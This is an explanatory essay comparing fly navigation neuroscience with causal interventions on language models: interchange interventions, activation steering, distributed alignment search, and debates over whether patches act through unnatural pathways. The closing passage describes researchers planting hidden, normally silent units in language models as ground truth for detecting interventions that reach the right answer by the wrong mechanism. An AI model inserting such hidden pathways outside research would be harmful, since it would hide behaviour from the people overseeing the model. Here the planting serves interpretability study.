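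The experiment included 16 flies with the light-sensitive protein and 10 control flies without it. In the control flies, the light did not measurably change FC2 activity, and the headings under the two lights overlapped much more. Because each fly's compass has its own offset from the landmark, the researchers could not predict which direction a fly would choose, but they could predict the difference between its two directions, since the offset cancels out.

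This is stronger evidence of readout than an increase in turning, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to make the fly settle on two courses separated by the predicted angle. However, flies that had been standing still took longer to reach the predicted heading or were less likely to reach it.

The experiment shows that the goal is read out from the FC2 neurons, but not that these neurons maintain it, because the light kept supplying the goal while the researchers measured the fly's heading. The FC2 bump also sometimes drifted when the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged. The goal may instead be stored in the strengths of connections to the FC2 neurons, or in some chemical change within them. Kim and colleagues showed that a heading was maintained, but did not clearly show that it was read out.

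The FC2 results are only indirect evidence that the fly reads its compass. To steer toward the goal direction set by stimulating FC2 neurons, the fly needs some estimate of its current heading, and the E-PG neurons connect directly to cells that receive both heading and goal signals.

### How the brain turns two angles into a steering command

These cells are called PFL3 neurons. One group connects to steering neurons, including DNa02, on the right side of the brain, and another connects to those on the left. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) studied how the two groups could produce a turn in the correct direction.

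In their model, both groups receive the same goal signal, but each receives a heading signal shifted by 67.5°, in opposite directions. A simplified version shows why the shifts matter. Suppose the heading and goal each arrive as a cosine pattern of activity across the cells. Each cell adds its two inputs and a constant of 2, so that the total can't be negative, and its firing rate is the square of the total. (The published models use different nonlinear rules.) Let e be the fly's heading minus its goal, which is negative when the fly faces left of the goal. The average firing rates are then

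right PFL3 = 5 + cos(e + 67.5°)

left PFL3 = 5 + cos(e − 67.5°)

and the steering signal is their difference:

right − left = −1.85 sin e.

A positive value turns the fly right and a negative value turns it left. A third group, the PFL2 neurons, receives a heading signal shifted by 180°, so its average rate is 5 − cos e.

| Direction the fly faces | Right PFL3 | Left PFL3 | Right − left | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
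| Toward the goal | 5.38 | 5.38 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 30° left of the goal | 5.79 | 4.87 | 0.92 | 4.13 |
| 90° left of the goal | 5.92 | 4.08 | 1.85 | 5.00 |
| Away from the goal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 0 | 6.00 |

The comparison works only because the firing rate is a nonlinear function of the input. If the cells only added their inputs, each cosine would average to zero, and both groups would have the same total activity whatever the heading. Westeinde and colleagues recorded from single cells and found that the goal changed how strongly a cell's firing depended on heading. The goal did not have the same effect on the cell's voltage, which suggests that the nonlinearity arises when the cell converts voltage into spikes.

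Their recordings from the left and right outputs also matched the model. The right side was most active when the fly faced somewhat left of its goal, and the left side was most active when the fly faced somewhat right of it. The difference between the sides predicted the fly's turning. These recordings combined signals from PFL2 and PFL3 neurons. The researchers inferred that PFL3 activity dominated because the combined signal was strongest near the goal, unlike the signal from PFL2 neurons alone.

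*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* adds an intervention on the same pathway. When the researchers stimulated PFL3 neurons on one side, flies turned toward that side, but flies without the light-sensitive protein did not. Strong stimulation of PFL1 neurons, which have a similar shape but different connections, had no significant effect on turning, so activity on one side of this brain region isn't enough by itself to make the fly turn. In 8% of the PFL3 trials, the fly failed to turn toward the stimulated side even though the neurons there were more active, so later stages can evidently block or override the signal.

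In the last row of the table, the fly faces directly away from its goal, and the two PFL3 groups balance just as they do when it faces the goal. With no other signal, the fly might keep walking the wrong way. But Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turned at least as fast after the landmark moved 180° as after it moved 90°. The PFL2 neurons could explain this, since they are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When the researchers stimulated these neurons with ATP, flies turned faster, often in an unpredictable direction, and those walking forward stepped backward. Flies without the ATP receptor served as controls. PFL2 activity seems to increase the speed of turning without setting its direction.

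Even when the whole visible scene rotated, flies often did not correct their course. While recording from PFL2 and PFL3 neurons, Westeinde and colleagues classed only 157 of 701 rotations of 90° as corrected, and 91 of 624 rotations of 180°. The voltage in these cells changed more when flies were holding a steady course and corrected the rotation than when their heading was less steady and they ignored it. The brain may therefore adjust how strongly the heading influences steering. If so, a fly can have a working compass and still ignore a false heading, and a low rate of correction after an ATP puff is not strong evidence that steering doesn't use the compass.

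### How well the experiments support readout

The case for readout rests on several experiments because no single one rules out every alternative. Kim and colleagues changed the E-PG neurons directly, and the resulting bump had a natural size, but in most of their experiments the fly had no task that required the compass. The ATP experiments used a suitable task but changed the compass through neurons that normally signal turning, and those neurons could have affected the legs by a separate route.

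The evidence from DNa02 also comes from a small sample. Rayshubskiy and colleagues started with eight recordings and excluded four because too few trials met their criteria. They did not set those criteria in advance, although they report that the exact thresholds made little difference. They pooled the 53 trials from the remaining four flies to test the direction of turning. Trials from the same fly may resemble one another, in which case these provide less evidence than 53 independent trials would.

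A more direct experiment would use light to set the heading represented by the E-PG neurons in walking flies that were holding a remembered course. The researchers would move the bump by, say, 30°, 60° and 90° in each direction and predict the turn before each trial. They would analyze every trial, whether or not the bump returned. If the fly turned by the predicted amounts, and PFL3 and DNa02 activity changed first, a separate effect of the turning signal would be much less likely to explain the turns. Silencing the E-PG neurons tests instead whether the fly needs them to hold its course.

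### What a model experiment would have to copy

The equivalent experiment on a language model would be an interchange intervention. For example, while the model answers a question about Friday, the researcher could insert an activation from a run on the same question about Tuesday. That activation would be closer to Kim and colleagues' natural-sized bump than an arbitrary vector would be.

The researcher would also need to predict the new answer in advance. If the question asks for the day three days later, replacing Friday with Tuesday should change the answer from Monday to Friday. A change to any other day would be like a fly turning by the wrong amount. As a control, the researcher could insert an activation from a different sentence that also mentions Friday, which should leave the answer the same. Like the test on flies without the light-sensitive protein, this control would show that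 the procedure alone does not change the output.

Finally, the researcher should record the later layers as well as the answer. In the standing fly, DNa02 responded to a smell even though the legs did not move. A model's later activations could likewise respond to the new day without changing its most likely answer. If the answer does change, the later activations can help show whether the model calculated it from the new day or reached it some other way.

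## Changing a value inside a model and predicting the output

Kim and colleagues had to grow a new bump in the fly's ring with a laser. In a language model, a researcher can copy an activation from one run into another exactly. This interchange intervention takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a base question, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and note the answer.
2. Run it on a source question, such as "What day is one day after Wednesday?", and save the activation at a chosen layer for the token "Wednesday".
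3. Run the base question again, but at that layer replace the activation for "Monday" with the saved one. Let the later layers continue as usual, and note the new answer.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that some researchers also use the term "activation patching" for removing an activation or transforming it in some other way.

Replacing the whole activation for "Monday" with the one for "Wednesday" before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the question, so any model that can do the task will change its answer. The swap is more informative at a later layer, or when the researcher replaces only part of the activation.

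### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

If changing an activation changes the model's answer, the activation affects the output. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, requires a stricter test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be following and specifies which part of the model corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces a variable's value with its value from a different input, and makes the matching swap in the model. If the algorithm correctly predicts the model's output after each swap, the results support the algorithm.

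Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives two pairs of shapes. It should output True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair match, then checks whether the two results agree.

Suppose the base input is pentagon–pentagon and triangle–square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is False. The source input is square–pentagon and triangle–triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the output is again False. If the researcher copies the source's result for the first pair into the base run, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's output should be True. To pass this test, the network must also output True, which it does for neither input alone. A network that solved the task without checking the pairs separately could give the right output for all 81 possible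 inputs and still fail.

Researchers can summarise many such tests with the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Mᵢ = Aᵢ]

Here N is the number of swaps, Mᵢ is the model's output after swap i, and Aᵢ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. This version weights all swaps equally, but the general definition allows other weights. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the model and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

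### The weekday example

A natural algorithm for calculating days of the week has two variables, the start day and the offset. It numbers the days from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7, adds the offset to the start day, and subtracts 7 if the total is more than 7. For "four days after Monday", the result is 1 + 4 = 5, or Friday. Overwriting the start day with Wednesday changes the result to 3 + 4 = 7, or Sunday.

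This prediction is useful only if other explanations predict a different answer. In the source question, "one day after" comes before "Wednesday", so the activation for "Wednesday" could contain the offset or even the answer, Thursday. The table shows what the model should answer under each hypothesis about what later layers use from the swapped activation.

| What later layers take from it | One day after Monday | Four days after Monday | Six days after Monday |
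|---|---|---|---|
| The start day | Thursday | Sunday | Tuesday |
| The source's finished answer | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday |
| The source's offset | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| A tendency to answer "Wednesday" | Wednesday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Nothing | Tuesday | Friday | Sunday |

Of the three questions, only the one about four days separates all five hypotheses. When the offset is one, the start-day and finished-answer hypotheses both predict Thursday, because the base and source questions have the same offset. A researcher who always matched the offsets could never tell these two hypotheses apart. Only the start-day hypothesis predicts that the answer will move two days later at every offset.

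Even a perfect score would be consistent with several algorithms. The model might rotate a point around a circle, add 3 and 4 as ordinary numbers and convert 7 to Sunday, or recall a memorised answer for each combination of day and offset. All three use the start day, so they all predict Sunday. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene on something that only one of them computes, as Feucht and colleagues did when they copied an ordinary sum into a question about months.

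### Writing a weekday onto the circle

Engels and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to intervene on circular representations of concepts in a language model. Their prompts had the form "Two days from Monday is", with seven start days and seven offsets. For each of the 49 prompts, they tried to change the start day to each of the six others, which gives 294 interventions.

They didn't copy an activation from a source run. They first reduced the activations for the start day to the five directions in which they varied most, then trained a linear probe to map them onto a circle. If Monday is day 0, day d belongs at

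(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7).

Wednesday, for example, is at (−0.22, 0.97). To overwrite Monday with Wednesday, they set the circular part of the activation to this point. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, in case the model also stored the original day outside the circle.

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing only two dimensions of the activation had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day, so two dimensions were nearly enough to convey the start day. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the start day to the last token of the prompt. After that, changing the activation at the original token is too late to have much effect on the output.

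Engels and colleagues also moved the point to other angles and distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius. They concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. This experiment comes close to the stricter test proposed earlier, in which only the angle should matter.

The study reported the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, rather than IIA. Logits are the scores that determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58. A difference of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original (e^2.58 ≈ 13), but another day could be more probable than either.

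IIA would have had its own problem, because even a perfect intervention scores low when the model is poor at the task. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 29. If an intervention made Llama treat each question exactly as if it had named the new day, Llama would still make its usual mistakes, and IIA over the 294 interventions would be 29/49, or 59%. A researcher could avoid this by comparing each answer with the model's own answer to the question about the new day, rather than with the correct answer. The month questions largely avoid the problem for Llama, which answered 143 of 144 correctly.

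Replacing the rest of the activation with its average also limits the conclusion. The experiment shows that the model can get the start day from the circle when the other directions contain no information about it. When the model runs normally, those directions may contain some of this information, and the model may use it.

### Moving along a fitted curve

An interchange intervention uses only activations that the model produces for some input, so it can replace Monday with Wednesday but doesn't show what an activation halfway between them would mean. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also studied intermediate activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32.

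By that layer the model has largely computed its answer, so they grouped the activations by the correct answer rather than the start day. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged each group, and fitted a smooth closed curve, called the activation manifold, through the seven averages.

They made a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the difference between two such lists, p and q, by the Hellinger distance:

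d(p, q) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

This distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. If the model is certain of its answers, Monday is at distance 1 from both Tuesday and Thursday. But the distance along the curve between two days increases with the number of days between them.

Before changing anything in the model, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether points far apart on one curve were also far apart on the other. For comparison, they measured straight-line distances between the activations.

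| Task | Correlation with output distance, along the activation curve | Correlation with output distance, in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |

We can see why straight lines fit worse by placing the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Monday is three times as far from Thursday as from Tuesday when measured around the circle, but only 2.2 times as far in a straight line.

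But the correlations for the curves are high partly because both curves pass through the days in calendar order. If the days are fairly evenly spaced, distances along the two curves will agree well even if the activations have no influence on the outputs. The correlations also come from the model's ordinary runs, so they are evidence only of association.

To get causal evidence, the researchers steered the model from each day of the week to every other day through 50 intermediate points, using 16 prompts. One set of paths followed the activation curve, and the other went straight between the days' average activations. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer became Tuesday, then Wednesday. On straight paths, probability often jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

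### Why the answer jumps

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the jumps to the straight path cutting through the inside of the loop, where natural activations don't occur. But if the loop were a flat circle, this shortcut alone would not cause them. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the point would still lie in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday, though at only 22% of the usual distance from the centre. If the later layers scored each day by how closely the activation matched that day's direction, Tuesday and Wednesday would still score highest, but by a small margin.

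The likely missing ingredient is that each day also has a component of its own. Near the output, an activation has to favour one particular word as well as a region of the week. Suppose this component is as large as the circular one. These are the scores halfway along the straight path:

| Contents of the activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular component only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
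| Circular component and one for each day | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The straight path mixes only Monday's and Thursday's components, so the answer in the second row jumps from Monday to Thursday without passing through Tuesday or Wednesday. This is a simplified calculation rather than a measurement on Llama, but it shows what kind of geometry would produce the jump.

The comparison also gives the curve an advantage. Researchers fitted the curve through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it is almost bound to produce those answers on the way.

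Wurgaft and colleagues put a number on how unnatural the outputs became by adding up their distances from the natural output curve. For a steered output p and the nearest natural output q, the distance was

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ).

The total was 0.34 for paths along the weekday curve and 0.93 for straight paths. For months it was 0.36 and 1.09. However, straight-line steering replaced the entire activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 dimensions used to fit it. Some of the difference may therefore come from erasing the rest of the prompt's activation rather than from the shape of the path.

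Another experiment is less open to these objections. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and had a computer search for activations that would produce those outputs, starting from a straight line. The search was not given the activation curve but moved toward it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

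These experiments change the answer shortly before the model gives it. They don't overwrite the start day, so they can't show whether changing Monday to Wednesday moves the answer by two days for every offset. Wurgaft and colleagues leave intermediate variables like the start day to future work.

### The gaps between the days

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the weekday curve in Llama 3.1 8B works more like seven separate states, although it looks continuous. The fly's bump, by contrast, can rest between any two neurons. Gupta and colleagues steered the activation for the weekday token at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the curve changed the output little near each day and a lot between days, so the output changed in seven jumps. The change was smoother when they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and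 colleagues had. Few layers remain after that point to turn a gradual change into a jump.

The gaps between days might still represent something, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation slightly toward Sunday, and "very late" toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw the same effect with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

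They then tested whether later layers read the time from these shifts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the curve, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. They also tested a second direction, which was the difference between late and early times with the part along the curve removed. A push of the same size in this direction moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. Position on the curve can be used to decode a little about the time of day, but the model appears to read the time from somewhere else.

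Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations between the directions of two days either. The activations stayed near the direction of one day and moved toward the centre. A smooth change in the output during steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses the intermediate states. Weekdays are a hard case for continuity because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues suggest testing continuous quantities, such as colour.

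### Changing a mean without changing the spread

The average of a list of numbers is a continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The paper treats these probabilities as the model's belief about how the list was generated.

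With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. The researchers took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and pushed them toward those for 700, either in a straight line or along the curve. If the push worked, the standard deviation should still have been 100 when the mean reached 500. The straight path moved the mean as intended but made the standard deviation much larger, while following the curve kept it far closer to 100.

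If the halfway activation had simply made the model mix the two distributions equally, the standard deviation would have been

√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224,

because each mean is 200 away from 500. The mean alone could not have revealed this error, so it helps to predict what an intervention should leave unchanged as well as what it should change.

A wide spread can also occur naturally, however. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Sarfati and colleagues used only numerical prompts. They intervened at the last layer, so this experiment too changes a nearly finished output.

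### Switching the output language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested a simpler prediction in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. Pushing an activation along a particular direction should change the language the model writes in. To find the direction for English and Chinese, Srivastav recorded activations for thousands of translated sentence pairs, found the main directions in which they varied, and chose the one that best separated the languages. The intervention was

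new activation = old activation + α × (average gap between the languages) × (language direction).

With α = 1, the push is as large as the average natural difference between the languages along that direction. The control was a push of the same size in a random direction. These are the results at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B with α = 5:

| Direction of the switch | Chinese characters after a push along the language axis | Chinese characters after a random push |
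|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese to English | 0.1% | 86.6% |

In the second case, 89.0% of the characters were Chinese without any push. The random push had little effect, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the switch. But a random direction is a weak control, because in a model with 2,048 dimensions it is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents. Pushing along another meaningful direction, such as formality, would be a stricter test of whether the effect is specific to language.

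A fivefold push may also take the activation far outside its natural range, and a change of language alone doesn't show that the model still works normally. Srivastav therefore gave Qwen 200 multiple-choice science questions in English. A moderate push made it reason in Chinese on 98% of them. Its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%, mostly because it sometimes failed to give an answer in a valid format. Of the valid answers, 92.5% were correct. After a strong push, every response contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

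The language axis result is good evidence that later processing responds to this direction. Srivastav describes the axis as a useful part of a possibly wider representation of language, and does not claim that the model needs it.

### Choosing what to swap

The studies above changed different things, including a whole activation, a point on a circle, a position on a curve and a single direction. Fly researchers can start from a distinct type of cell, such as the E-PG neurons. But in a language model, the same vector contains the day, the grammar, the language and much else, and most of its numbers contribute to several of these.

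A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose two units encode the start day s and the offset k like this:

u₁ = 2s + k

u₂ = −s + 2k

For "four days after Monday", the start day is s = 1 and the offset is k = 4, so the units (u₁, u₂) have the values (6, 7). For "one day after Wednesday", s = 3 and k = 1, so the values are (7, −1). Copying u₁ alone from the second question to the first gives (7, 7), which decodes to a start day of 1.4 and an offset of 4.2. Copying u₂ alone gives a start day of 2.6 and an offset of 0.8. Neither copy changes the start day to 3 while keeping the offset at 4, so a researcher might conclude that the model has no variable for the start day.

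But the combination 2u₁ − u₂ equals 5s and doesn't depend on the offset. If the researcher copies only this combination and keeps u₁ + 2u₂, which equals 5k, the units' values become (10, 5). The start day is now 3, the offset is still 4, and the answer is Sunday. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them and rotates the result back.

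Distributed alignment search learns the rotation that gives the best IIA. Some models may need curved coordinates instead, and Geiger and colleagues treat each choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. But a good score is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom, because a complicated enough transformation can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. Wurgaft and colleagues propose using positions on curves fitted to natural activations as the units, partly to limit this freedom. These curves can still pass through regions with no natural activations, as in the weekday gaps.

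Even for a single concept, the effect of an intervention depends on how the direction or plane was found. Srivastav compared the language axis with a common method that finds directions from contrasting examples, using pushes of matched size. In Qwen 3.5-2B, the axis switched English to Chinese 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the other method. For the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues found that the plane they had fitted at layer 8 of Mistral had almost no effect at layer 6, while a plane found by another method worked well at both layers.

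### What models make easier

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a deep learning model exactly. The fly experiments were less exact and much smaller. Rayshubskiy and colleagues, for example, tested the direction of the fly's turns on 53 trials. For weekdays alone, Wurgaft and colleagues combined 42 pairs of days, 50 points and 16 prompts, which makes 33,600 runs for each steering method.

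Repeating a question adds no evidence if the model's calculation is the same each time, so the questions have to vary. Even thousands of runs on one sentence template may be weak evidence of how the model handles dates in ordinary text.

One advantage of studying the fly is that researchers can check whether its compass keeps a new heading. In a transformer, a changed activation can last through the layers even if nothing maintains it. An interchange intervention can therefore support the claim that later stages read a value, but on its own it provides almost no evidence about whether the model maintains that value.

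The fly experiment most similar to the weekday swap set two goals in the FC2 neurons. The unknown alignment of each fly's compass cancelled out of the predicted angle between the fly's two courses. The number of days in the weekday question cancels in the same way, so the predicted shift is always two days.

### What a successful swap leaves open

Suppose a model is good at the task, and a researcher replaces its activation for Monday with its activation for Wednesday at one layer and token. If all the answers move by two days, the swapped activation contains something that later layers use as the start day for those questions.

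Replacing the whole activation brings in some of the source sentence's context along with its day. Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day varied widely across 32,799 short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, mostly because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. In their steering experiments, they avoided transferring this context by adding only the average difference between the activations for two days. Another precaution is to use many different source sentences for Wednesday and check that they all have the same effect.

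Predicting the output correctly after changing an activation also doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that activation. The model might store the start day in two places and use whichever signal is stronger. A strong enough change to either could then control the answer. An artificial value can also produce the predicted answer by activating a mechanism that the model rarely uses.

It also remains unclear how the model calculates. Engels and colleagues succeeded in writing a day onto the circle, but the model could still be using the base-10 addition that Feucht and colleagues found, because it could take the day from the circle and convert it to a number before adding.

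## When an intervention gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism

When a researcher changes part of a model's activation, the result may be an activation that no input produces. The later layers may still compute the answer the researcher predicted, but through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally. The experiment then shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from what it usually does.

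### A patch along two directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes in a number x and returns the same number:

unit 1 = x

unit 2 = 0

unit 3 = x

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 carries the input but doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. Unit 2 is always 0, although changing it would strongly affect the output, so they call it dormant. Only unit 3 passes the input on to the output.

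Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). To patch along a single direction v, a vector of length 1, the researcher transfers only the part of this difference that lies along v:

patched state = base + [(source − base) · v] v

Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, because the difference has a component of 4/√2 along v.

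| What the researcher copies from the source | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the part along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the output we would expect if v stored the input. This holds for any pair of inputs, so the patch's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. But it works by setting unit 2 to 2, a value that unit never otherwise has. The inputs differ in unit 1, and because v is tilted, the patch adds half of that difference to unit 2. Copying both units in full from the source has no effect, because unit 2 is 0 there too.

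### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. If a sentence introduces Mary and John, then breaks off as John is giving someone a bottle of milk, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, sits between these two groups of heads and had seemed to contribute very little.

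The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction that encodes the order of the names. They searched among the MLP's neurons and in the residual stream, the running vector to which every component adds its output. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% reverses the average preference.

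| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP behaves like units 1 and 2 of the small network. Copying all of it does nothing useful, but copying one direction has a clear effect. Most of this effect disappears without the part of the direction that doesn't influence later layers. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't influence later layers, which leaves plenty of room for such directions. The researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's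 weights with random numbers. They expect similar directions in any unused MLP that lies between two communicating components.

Alternatively, the MLP may contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and the patch may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that so many MLPs contain signals that cancel almost exactly.

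*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" because natural activations vary partly in directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine direction will usually have a part with no effect too. Its example is unit 3 of the small network, which both sides accept as genuine. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of unit 3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the genuine direction appears to fail the test.

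That result depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1. If we rescale it first, the patched output is 5. But the false direction v then also gives 5, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction, and the test always patches along it. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6, which is better than unit 3. The test therefore can't separate genuine from false directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers use hundreds of dimensions of the MLP.

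Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they think a patch that switches 4.2% of the answers has failed to find anything. They point out that the other measure can be large even when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference for it has halved. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a job, so three components with effects of this size would together switch the answer.

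When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got nearly the same results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree that the order of the names is in the residual stream after layer 8 and that the MLP contributes little. They disagree about what a successful patch would mean in a place the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues would treat such a patch, if confirmed, as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what the network could do. But the patch along v is misleading as evidence that later stages read a value, because that claim is about what the network normally does.

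### Harmless and harmful departures

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention produces an unnatural activation. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 41% further from the centre than the disc's edge. Grant and colleagues prove that almost every shape has this problem. They also measured how far three common intervention methods, including DAS, moved language models' activations from natural ones.

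Some departures are harmless. The later weights may discard the unnatural part, or the later layers may use only the sign of a number, so an unusual size makes no difference. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive for natural inputs. They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control a model's output may not care which pathway an intervention uses.

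Their example of a hidden pathway starts from an activation of four numbers, (a, b, c, d), which feeds three units:

unit 1 = [0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5]₊

unit 2 = [b − 0.5]₊

unit 3 = [a + b − c − d]₊

As in the ring equation, the brackets replace negative values with zero. The network reports class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units.

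A common way to turn B into A is to add the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A, as predicted. But the response comes entirely from unit 3, which is silent for all four natural activations. If we move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the units add up to zero and the network outputs B again.

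An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. A context signal of 0.8 is normally too weak to make the network answer C, but it is strong enough after the same edit. An experimenter who tested the edit only with weaker context signals would miss this effect.

To keep interventions closer to natural activations, they added a penalty to the DAS training objective:

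total loss = DAS loss + ε [½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)]

Here ĥ is the patched activation, and h* is the average of natural activations in which the variables already have the intended values. The
strength of the penalty is ε, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a weak penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial network, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes that the search had not used.

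The penalty discourages all departures, including harmless ones, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Planting a hidden pathway

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

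[u · x − b]₊

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the highest value that u · x reached on any of their prompts, so the unit stays silent in normal runs. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u turns it on. After each intervention, the researchers switched the planted pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the success was false.

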